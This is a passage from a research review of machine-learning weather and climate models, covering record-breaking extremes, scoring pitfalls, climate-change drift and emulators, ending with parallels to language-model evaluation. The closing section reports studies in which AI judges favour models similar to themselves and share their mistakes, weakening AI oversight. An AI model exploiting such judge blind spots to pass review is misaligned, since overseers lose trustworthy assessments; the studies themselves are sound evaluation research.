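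This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on storms elsewhere. It is a weaker test of extrapolation than the cyclone experiment because it capped the rainfall in the training data instead of removing the storms. GraphCast learned from the altered data that even very moist storms bring no more than 30 mm, which is false. A model that could have extrapolated from weaker storms might still have learned this limit.

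GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain that was within its training range. For five storms from 2020–2023 that brought about 90–100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. Training on similar storms is therefore not enough for an accurate forecast of the heaviest rain.

These are all comparisons with ERA5. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm in 24 hours and one station in the country recorded 259.5 mm. Those point measurements are not comparable with a 12-hour average over 100 km, so they do not show how accurate ERA5 was. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, but the study does not compare its accuracy with that of the learned models.

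### What transfer requires in a data-sparse region

Transfer between regions is encouraging for places with short or patchy records, because a model can learn from similar storms elsewhere even when a storm is new to the region. Sun and colleagues suggest that this could help in Africa, where rainfall records are sparse. But success in Dubai depended on conditions that may not hold in other places.

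Transfer from other regions requires training data that contain similar storms with realistic intensities. Storms like Dubai's had occurred across the northern mid-latitudes, including in well-observed regions. The storms most like those over the Congo Basin are probably over the Amazon and the tropical oceans, where measurements are also sparse. If ERA5's physics-based model produces too little rain in that type of storm everywhere, transfer would spread the error to new places instead of correcting it.

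The starting analysis also has to contain the conditions that produce the storm. In Dubai, the pressure pattern was ordinary but the northward flow of moisture was unprecedented for the area. Where few instruments measure humidity and wind, an analysis could miss such a flow, leaving the model without the input it needs to forecast exceptional rain. Local effects, such as those of a particular mountain valley, may not transfer between regions at all.

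Researchers could adapt the western Pacific experiment by removing the heaviest rain over one well-observed region from the training data, retraining a model, and comparing its forecasts there with rain gauge measurements. This would directly test how well the model can apply what it learned from other regions, although it would not reproduce the poor starting analyses of a region that really lacks observations.

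When a learned model predicts the large-scale pattern correctly but makes the rainfall too weak, a physics-based model can supply the rainfall. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) gives an example from the July 2023 floods in northern China. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the surrounding weather, compared with three days ahead when the US weather agency's global model supplied it.

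### Do learned models fail on records?

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so most studies test existing models on events that broke records after the training period. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on land outside Antarctica. It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid cell went beyond every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

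The learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES had the lowest RMSE on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days. Results for 2018 were similar. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records.

The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. Errors from HRES, a physics-based model, grew much less, and barely grew for cold records.

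Forecast errors can grow with extreme heat even when a model has no ceiling on the temperatures it can predict, because averaging also pulls forecasts towards ordinary weather. Suppose a model forecasts the average of the possible outcomes and explains 90% of the variance in temperature. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, its forecasts will on average be 1°C too low on days that turn out 10°C warmer than usual, and 1.5°C too low on days that are 15°C warmer. With a hard ceiling, each degree above it would add a full degree to the error, so how fast errors grow is better evidence of a ceiling than the fact that they grow.

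The choice of reference could also have helped HRES. In the main comparison, the researchers scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, which is slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the heat and cold records found in ERA5. But HRES also did better than versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's analysis and were scored against it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

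Scoring forecasts only when a record occurred creates a different problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. This scoring ignores false alarms, so a forecaster does best by always predicting a record.

For example, suppose a town's record high is 40°C. Over 100 summer days, the temperature reaches 42°C on ten and 38°C on the other 90. The table compares four forecasters who each day forecast either 38°C or 42°C. Lower scores are better.

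| Forecaster | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms | Mean squared error, record days only | Mean squared error, all days | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a record | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Bold | 5 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Cautious | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Never predicts a record | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

When forecasts are scored only on record days, a forecaster who always predicts a record gets a perfect score, and the bold forecaster beats the cautious one. The cautious forecaster does better than the bold one when every day is scored.

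The weighted score in the last column focuses on temperatures above the record but still counts false alarms. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a record t, it is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. In the example, a missed record costs 4 and a false alarm costs 12. The weighted score has its own weakness, as the cautious forecaster scores no better than the one who never predicts a record. It would be a poor guide for an emergency service that considers a missed heatwave much worse than a false alarm.

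Biegert and colleagues applied both kinds of score to 2022 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using ECMWF's analysis as the reference for all four. On heat records, the results for HRES and Aurora roughly match those of the bold and cautious forecasters above. In the next table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not occur.

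| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

When the evaluation counted only records that actually occurred, HRES was generally best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. On the weighted score, HRES was worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. False alarms made up 65–86% of its weighted score, while missed records made up most of the scores for Aurora and Pangu-Weather.

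Biegert and colleagues also used a version of the potential CRPS that counts only errors beyond the record. Once every model's forecasts were recalibrated, HRES no longer led consistently, and most of the difference between models disappeared. In a separate test on 2020 weather, with ERA5 as the reference, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*) found that GraphCast beat HRES on this measure for every variable and type of record.

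Zhang is an author of both the study that favoured HRES and the October 2026 study that questioned its scoring. The first study already included two tests that address the objection. One varied how readily each model predicted a record and found that, when the models caught the same share of records, a smaller share of HRES's warnings were false. The other scored cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES had the lower error.

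These checks count false alarms, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot explain their results. The studies may disagree because they adjust the forecasts differently. Zhang and colleagues applied one common adjustment, scaled to local variability, whereas Biegert and colleagues recalibrated each grid cell separately. Separate recalibration can remove local errors, but it needs good local data, which data-sparse regions lack.

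### Ensemble forecasts of record heat

An ensemble avoids some of these difficulties because it can give a 20% chance of a record without having to predict one outright. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for record heat was 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and FGN's was 24% better.

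Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, so ECMWF missed many of these records because its ensemble was too narrow. However, the correction improved ECMWF's Brier score by only 14%, and both learned models still scored better.

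Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES does well on record-breaking weather in other studies because it is a single run and does not smooth out extremes as an average does. That is probably only part of the explanation, because random variation unrelated to the outcome adds to the squared error on record days as well as ordinary ones. A run chosen at random should therefore have a larger squared error than its ensemble's average even when a record is broken.

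HRES was warmer than the ensemble average on more than 80% of records, whereas a random run would be warmer on about half. Either HRES was generally warmer than the ensemble, or it had better information about those days. Biegert and colleagues' results support the first explanation for heat, since HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so it may have a real advantage there. Some of that advantage could come from scoring HRES against ECMWF's own analysis.

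The choice of reference dataset matters even more for records than for ordinary weather. ECMWF's analysis had 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 occurred in both at the same place and time. The two datasets also put the records in different parts of Africa. Where thermometers are sparse, it may be impossible to tell whether a record occurred, let alone which model forecast it best.

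When scored against ERA5, FGN and GenCast lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. In tests on 2020 weather, an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against ECMWF's analysis. Each version did best against the kind of data it had trained on, just as the models did in India.

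The learned models also beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against measurements from 5,778 stations, but by a smaller margin. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 7% better. The station measurements are not a fully independent check, because both ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis assimilate them. When the forecasts were scored against ECMWF's analysis, the learned models' advantage was smallest over Africa and the southern mid-latitudes.

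Wessel and colleagues show that these ensembles were no worse than ECMWF's at forecasting record heat in 2022, but they note that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation.

### Newer cyclone forecasts and generated storms

Newer ensemble models forecast the positions of strong cyclones well but still make the storms too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

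The training data could be the cause. ERA5's peak winds in cyclones are too weak, and FGN and GenCast kept wind strengths close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. Blurring is a less convincing explanation, because these models produce separate possible forecasts instead of one average. If a reanalysis never contains a cyclone's true strength, that strength is missing from the training data, much as it was when Sun and colleagues withheld storms on purpose. The same could happen with heavy rain or extreme cold in a region where the reanalysis always underestimates them.

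Events can also be rare for reasons other than their strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A study that selects storms only by wind speed would miss this weakness.

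Researchers could fill gaps in the training data with artificial storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting state of a forecast for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They chose the changes so that the forecast storm would turn west and strike the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell to more than 20 hPa below Sandy's.

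This shows that a weather model can produce an extreme storm from a nearly ordinary starting state. It does not test forecast accuracy, because no such storm occurred. It also does not show that the model can extrapolate, because a storm stronger than Sandy may not be stronger than every similar storm on record. If a learned model cannot produce storms above a certain strength, a model trained on its artificial storms could have the same limit. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models a more promising source of artificial storms.

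### Combining retraining with tests on real records

The models in the cyclone experiment differed only in their training data, so differences in their forecasts can be attributed to that data. Testing already trained models on record-breaking weather does not isolate the cause, because a poor forecast may come from missing training examples, blurring, a bad starting state or errors in the reference data. Many local records also resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a learned model trains on both.

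But the cyclone experiment was also unusually severe. It removed every storm below 988 hPa from training and tested the model on storms below 970 hPa, so the model had to predict storms at least 18 hPa deeper than any similar storm it had trained on. Many real records exceed the previous one by a much smaller margin. The record studies show how current models handle the margins that occur in practice, across several variables and most of the world's land. Their samples are smaller than the number of broken records suggests, though, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells.

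In a combined experiment, researchers would retrain a current ensemble model several times, removing a larger share of the most extreme heat from the training data each time. They could score every version against station observations, counting false alarms. If the forecasts worsened gradually, a small gap in the training data would do little harm. A sudden drop in skill just beyond the hottest remaining example would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling than the record studies have provided.

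## Learned models in a warmer or colder climate

The effect of climate change on learned models is hard to test because there are no observations for future years such as 2049. Researchers have to take both the starting states and the reference from a physics-based simulation, so the score only measures how far the learned model departs from that simulation. In the analysis equation, this amounts to giving observations zero weight everywhere. Tests on past climates can use measurements, but there are fewer of them further back in time.

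### Forecasts from 1955, 2023 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They used AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to make ten-day forecasts starting on every day of three years. The initial states for 2023 came from ECMWF's operational analysis, and those for 2049 came from a simulation with a version of the IFS coupled to an ocean model. The simulated 2049 world is 2.9°C warmer than before industrialization and 1.5°C warmer than in 2023. The models had trained mainly on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 or 2018.

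The 1955 starting states came from ERA5. That year was about 1.4°C colder than 2023 and stands in for the pre-industrial climate, which has no suitable reference data. ERA5 had about 5,000 observations a day over land in 1955, compared with an average of 10,000–20,000 from 1979 to 2020, and no satellite data. Temperature errors were larger in 1955 than in 2023, but either the colder climate or the poorer starting states could explain this.

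The temperature RMSE was about the same in 2049 as in 2023, which suggests that day-to-day weather works in much the same way in a warmer world. However, the simulation used as the reference may make the models look more accurate than they are. Over the first two forecast days, AIFS had even lower errors in 2049 than in 2023. Rackow and colleagues suspect this is because the simulation comes from the IFS, and both AIFS and GraphCast had extra training on IFS data.

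The average errors were less reassuring. The table shows roughly how much the global temperature changed over ten days, relative to the reference:

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3°C | Near zero | −0.4°C |
| GraphCast | +0.3°C | Near zero | Near zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3°C | −0.3°C | −0.7°C |

Pangu-Weather's forecasts for 2049 cooled by 0.07°C a day and AIFS's by 0.04°C, towards the climate of their training data. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.03°C a day in 2023, so the warmer climate added about 0.04°C a day, about as much as it did in AIFS. The same drift towards the training climate should have slowed Pangu-Weather's cooling in the colder climate of 1955, but it did not.

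The three years have different references, which alone could create a bias. To check this, Rackow and colleagues also used the simulation's own weather for 2020, 2025 and 2049 as both starting state and reference. The strong cold bias again appeared only in 2049.

### Opposite errors in a global average

In 2049, GraphCast cooled over land and warmed over the tropical oceans. These errors cancelled in the global average, which stayed almost level and made GraphCast seem the best of the three models. AIFS cooled over land in a similar pattern but stayed close to the simulation over most of the ocean, so its global average fell.

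A simplified example shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose two models are both 1°C too cold over land, which covers 29% of the globe. One is also 0.41°C too warm over the ocean, and the other has no ocean bias. The last column is the square root of the area-averaged squared bias, in which opposite errors do not cancel.

| Model | Land bias | Ocean bias | Global bias | Size of regional biases |
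|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors | −1.0°C | +0.41°C | 0.0°C | 0.64°C |
| Land error only | −1.0°C | 0.0°C | −0.29°C | 0.54°C |

The model with no global bias has the larger regional biases. If each model also has a random error of 2.5°C, their RMSEs are 2.58°C and 2.56°C, so RMSE would barely distinguish the models.

Maps of the bias also give clues to its cause. Over land, the forecasts cooled most where the simulated 2049 was much warmer than 2023, including parts of southern Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya. All three models' forecasts also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. None of the models takes sea ice as an input, so their forecasts drifted towards the temperatures that were normal there when the ice was more extensive. AIFS already had a cold bias in 2023 in polar regions with unusually little ice.

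In a conference abstract, *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) repeated the test with GraphCast, AIFS, NeuralGCM and GenCast. GraphCast's cooling was again concentrated over land, mainly in the northern hemisphere and in summer. GenCast instead became too warm over the southern oceans. Accuracy fell most near the poles. GenCast had lost nearly all its skill by day ten of its 2049 forecasts, while AIFS and NeuralGCM were the steadiest. All four models learned from ERA5, so their differences must come largely from how they were built and trained.

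### Winters that resemble the past

Forecasts of recent weather already show a cold bias. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes studied FourCastNet-SFNO, whose training data end in 2015, and Pangu-Weather. They compared forecasts for the five winters from December 2020 to February 2025 with ERA5:

| Bias over land | FourCastNet-SFNO | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
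| Average, 2 days ahead | −0.35°C | −0.26°C |
| Average, 9 days ahead | −0.45°C | −0.07°C |
| Hottest 10% of temperatures, 9 days ahead | −0.91°C | −0.34°C |
| Coldest 10% of temperatures, 9 days ahead | About zero | +0.12°C |

The forecast temperatures most resembled those of 15–20 years earlier, or 20–25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Pangu-Weather's bias at nine days also differed by region. It was small on average, but the forecasts were too cold in most places, though not in Asia.

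Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the hottest temperatures have the largest bias because the training data contain too few examples of modern heat. Blurring, which narrows the range of forecast temperatures, could produce the same pattern. For FourCastNet-SFNO, a uniform bias of −0.45°C and a narrowing of 0.45°C at each end would give a bias of −0.9°C at the hottest temperatures and zero at the coldest, almost exactly what they found. For Pangu-Weather, a uniform bias of −0.1°C and a narrowing of 0.2°C at each end would give a result close to theirs.

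The average bias may have more than one cause. The forecasts started from US analyses, so part of the two-day bias could be a difference between those analyses and ERA5. A pull towards the training climate should make the bias grow with lead time, which happened in FourCastNet-SFNO but not in Pangu-Weather. There was no physics-based forecast for comparison, only one that repeated the temperature from nine days earlier. That forecast had almost no bias, but about 90% of its days were also in the reference.

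### Evidence of stable accuracy

Other studies find little loss of accuracy after the training period. Chen and colleagues saw no clear decline in the accuracy of wind forecasts for northern Norway. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), which covers GraphCast forecasts for 1979–2024, reports no significant trend since 1980 in the error of two-day forecasts of mid-level pressure height. However, most of those years were in the training data, and versions trained on data up to 2020 did better in recent years than versions trained only up to 2017.

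A forecast's cold bias can grow while its RMSE stays nearly the same. If a forecast has a random error of 2.5°C, a bias of −0.35°C raises its RMSE by only 1%, to 2.52°C. The bias matters more to someone who adds up forecasts over a winter, for example to estimate heating demand, because the random errors then largely cancel.

*Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) found that a model with fixed parameters had larger temperature errors in periods when ERA5's temperatures were further from their historical distribution. Continually correcting the forecasts for recent persistent errors kept their accuracy steadier. This correction needs recent reference data, so in a data-sparse region it could add errors in that data to the forecast.

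### Learned models that run for decades

Most learned weather models are not designed to run for more than a couple of weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a year and found that some became unstable, some drifted, and some lost the seasonal cycle. The unstable models amplified small, rapid fluctuations, while the stable ones damped them.

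Climate emulators are learned models designed to run for years or decades. Most simulate only the atmosphere and receive sea surface temperature and sea ice as inputs. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, steps forward six hours at a time on a 1° grid. Nvidia's cBottle uses sea surface temperatures to generate each snapshot of the atmosphere independently of the previous one. NeuralGCM, which is partly physics-based, can also serve as a climate emulator. The main versions of all three learned from ERA5, but some versions of ACE2 learned from physics-based simulations instead.

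Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2 on 1996–2010, years its developers had left out of training. Its winters over land were 0.35°C too cold on average, again resembling those of 15–20 years earlier. ACE2 had trained on warmer years from 2011 to 2022 and received carbon dioxide concentration as an input, so a lack of warm examples cannot fully explain the bias. The errors were largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

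*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators under common rules. Each received observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979–2024. All had trained only on ERA5 data from before 2015, except DLESyM (from the University of Washington and Nvidia), which had a slight advantage because its training data ran to mid-2016. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and two versions of ArchesWeather captured the higher temperatures of 2015–2024 better than the others did. ACE2.1, cBottle and a monthly model called MD-1.5 warmed too little.

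Most of the emulators also reproduced ERA5's average climate more closely than did CM4, a physics-based model from the US agency NOAA. This test was much easier for the emulators because they had trained on ERA5, whereas CM4's developers had not tuned it to match ERA5.

### Warmer seas

A standard test of climate models raises the sea surface temperature by 2°C or 4°C everywhere and leaves everything else unchanged. In physics-based models, the air over the ocean warms by about as much as the sea, and the air over land warms more because land surfaces are drier. Henn and colleagues found three kinds of response among the emulators:

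| Emulators | Air over the ocean | Air over land |
|---|---|---|
| High-resolution NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Warms about as much as the sea | Warms more than over the ocean |
| Both versions of ArchesWeather | Warms | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools in places |

It is physically implausible for land to cool when the sea warms. One possible cause is the way developers filled in the sea temperature over land, where there is none. Some used a constant, which stayed the same in the warming tests. But land warmed in ArchesWeather, which used a constant, and cooled in ACE2.1, which did not. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as the design of the neural network, must also matter.

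The learned models did better on rainfall. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) warmed the sea by 2°C in ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle and compared them with NOAA's physics-based AM4. Global rainfall increased in every learned model about as much as in AM4, close to the 3% per degree typical of physics-based models. Extreme daily rainfall in the tropics rose by 3.1–4.5% per degree in the learned models and 4.6% in AM4.

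The emulators probably do well on rainfall because today's weather already contains the relationships they need. Warmer air can hold more moisture, and tropical rain increases sharply once the air is moist enough. However, Zhang and Merlis found errors that partly cancel. In the warmer climate, some emulators started heavy rain at too low a moisture level, which added rain, but increased it too little in the moistest air. A nearly correct global total can therefore hide errors in different kinds of weather, just as GraphCast's global temperature hid regional errors.

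Other responses were clearly wrong. ACE2 and cBottle lacked the extra warming high in the tropical atmosphere that AM4 and NeuralGCM produced. In cBottle, the Earth absorbed so much more sunlight that an ocean whose temperature was free to change would have kept warming without limit. cBottle's response was stable when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea. The training data contain El Niño events, which resemble these warm patches, but nothing like a uniformly warmer ocean.

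NeuralGCM was closest to AM4 overall, but it was not always stable. With one set of sea temperatures, it broke down after 2°C of warming. The public version also drifted and eventually failed on Nvidia processors, so the researchers ran it on Google processors.

### Carbon dioxide as a calendar

Carbon dioxide rose in almost every year of the training period, so a model can use it to identify the year instead of learning how it affects the atmosphere. Henn and colleagues excluded it as an input for this reason. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ACE2 that does receive it and was trained on SHiELD, a physics-based model. They held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the sea warm as observed. ACE2's global air temperature rose by only 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, whereas a physics-based model reproduces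 the historical warming in this kind of test, because the warmer sea heats the air.

A second version of ACE2, connected to a simple ocean, was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times the recent carbon dioxide level. When Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the lower atmosphere reached its final state within about 90 days, although the ocean had barely warmed. Rainfall initially fell by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD.

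To separate the two influences, Clark and colleagues ran nine new SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed by 1°C a year for five years, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of and four times a central value. They trained a new emulator on a mixture of these simulations and earlier kinds. With 4°C of sea warming, its temperature response had an RMSE of only 0.22°C relative to SHiELD's, and it followed the gradual adjustment to quadrupled carbon dioxide. A version trained without the new simulations was less accurate in both tests. The new emulator used about 25% less training data than either earlier version, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

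In one of four 1,000-year runs of the emulator with constant carbon dioxide, the upper atmosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and global temperature then rose by 1.6°C in about eight years. The emulator also has no inputs for methane or airborne particles, which can change independently of carbon dioxide. SamudrACE, a newer system, adds a learned ocean to ACE2, but *GCMagicc v1* (2026) notes that SamudrACE was trained on a climate simulation with constant pre-industrial conditions.

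ERA5 offers no such choice of experiments, because there is only one historical record. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) instead hid up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step so the model could not depend too heavily on any one input. Carbon dioxide was not an input. Masking reduced the underestimate of the warming trend for 2015–2024 from 0.28°C to 0.18°C per decade, but total atmospheric water drifted further from ERA5.

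### What agreement with a physics-based model establishes

When a physics-based model supplies both the training data and the reference, the reference has no missing observations or representativeness errors, so any failure must come from the emulator or its training. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied heatwaves this way in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. They trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim data and compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 PlaSim simulations. The emulator misjudged how often heatwaves occur, even those expected every few decades. Its estimate for French heatwaves expected once in 2,000 years matched PlaSim's, but only because the two models' return-period curves happened to cross there.

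An emulator that passes such a test can replace that particular physics-based model under the conditions tested. It can pass even if the physics-based model is wrong, because an accurate emulator would reproduce that model's errors, just as a learned weather model can reproduce errors in ERA5.

Comparing an emulator trained on ERA5 with a separately developed physics-based model is a more independent check. Agreement is most convincing for responses that physical theory explains and most physics-based models share, such as the extra warming over land. It is much less convincing for sunlight reflected by clouds, for which physics-based models give different results. The reference models in the two warming studies are not independent of each other, because AM4 is the atmospheric part of CM4.

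Learned models can be tested against measurements of the warming that has already happened. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls success on the historical climate necessary but insufficient, since future conditions will differ. Sparse observations also limit the historical test. In ERA5, for example, rainfall has increased along the central Pacific rain belt, a trend that most emulators fail to reproduce. But Henn and colleagues note that ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match observational datasets, so part of the mismatch may be an error in ERA5.

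## What carries over to tests of other AI models

Developers often need to score language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on questions without a ready answer key. Many use another language model as the judge, much as forecasters rely on a reanalysis where there are no thermometers. Researchers have studied what happens when a judge shares a model's mistakes, when a language has little written data, and when the answer key is wrong. They used only language-model data, so the parallels with weather forecasting are this report's inferences from their results.

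### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across companies.

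This distorts scores when a model judges others against its own answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right, 58 of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 18 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 11 of those, the judge marks 69 of the weaker model's answers as correct instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those 12 as mistakes, so even if it accepts five of the stronger model's wrong answers, that model scores 83 instead of 90.

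Kim and colleagues found both effects in real judges. HRES was at a similar disadvantage in northern Norway, where some of its differences from ERA5 were improvements but counted as errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The same questions also exist in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's true accuracy and a measure of its similarity to the judge:

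similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, so a positive value means that the models' mistakes overlap more than chance would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35–0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

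Using several judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

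n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six leading models raised this number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. Independence is no substitute for accuracy, as representativeness error shows for weather stations.

AI judges can still agree closely with people. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts matched human ones on 90–93% of answers and ranked four models in the same order. It overrated its own answers by 2.0 percentage points and the other three models' answers by 0.9–1.5. But in *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an AI judge ranked them far below GPT-5.2's. That judge did better when it only had to check whether a review covered the expected papers. Checking content may be easier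 for AI judges than assessing quality, although the two studies used different judges.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two unrelated models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially and in some cases became slightly negative.

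But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard when all the models make the same mistake on it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. Likewise, the spread of ERA5's ten copies doesn't show errors that all ten share.

Why two models make the same mistake matters less for grading than for understanding the models. If a judge model chooses the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it accepts that answer whether the question was hard or the two models had similar training.

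Shared mistakes also matter when one model is trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had already specialized in the task. The stronger models became more accurate than their teachers, much as GraphCast avoided most of the intermittent errors in ERA5 over Ethiopia. They gained most when their mistakes differed from the teacher's.

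### Languages with little written data

Every model tested in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) was more accurate on average in English than in African languages. Models tended to do better in languages with more available data, such as Zulu and Hausa, than in languages with less, such as Wolof. The shortage of data also makes good tests scarce. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test for African languages, uses health claims translated from English because there were too few native-language sources.

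Languages with little training text are only partly comparable to data-sparse weather regions. A weather model has plenty of training data for Chad, though of doubtful quality, whereas a language model has relatively little Wolof text to train on. Machine-translated text is closer to a reanalysis, because it fills the gap with another model's output.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, language models that choose among fixed options and give each a probability, on matched questions in 14 languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. The average drop was 1.6 percentage points in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil.

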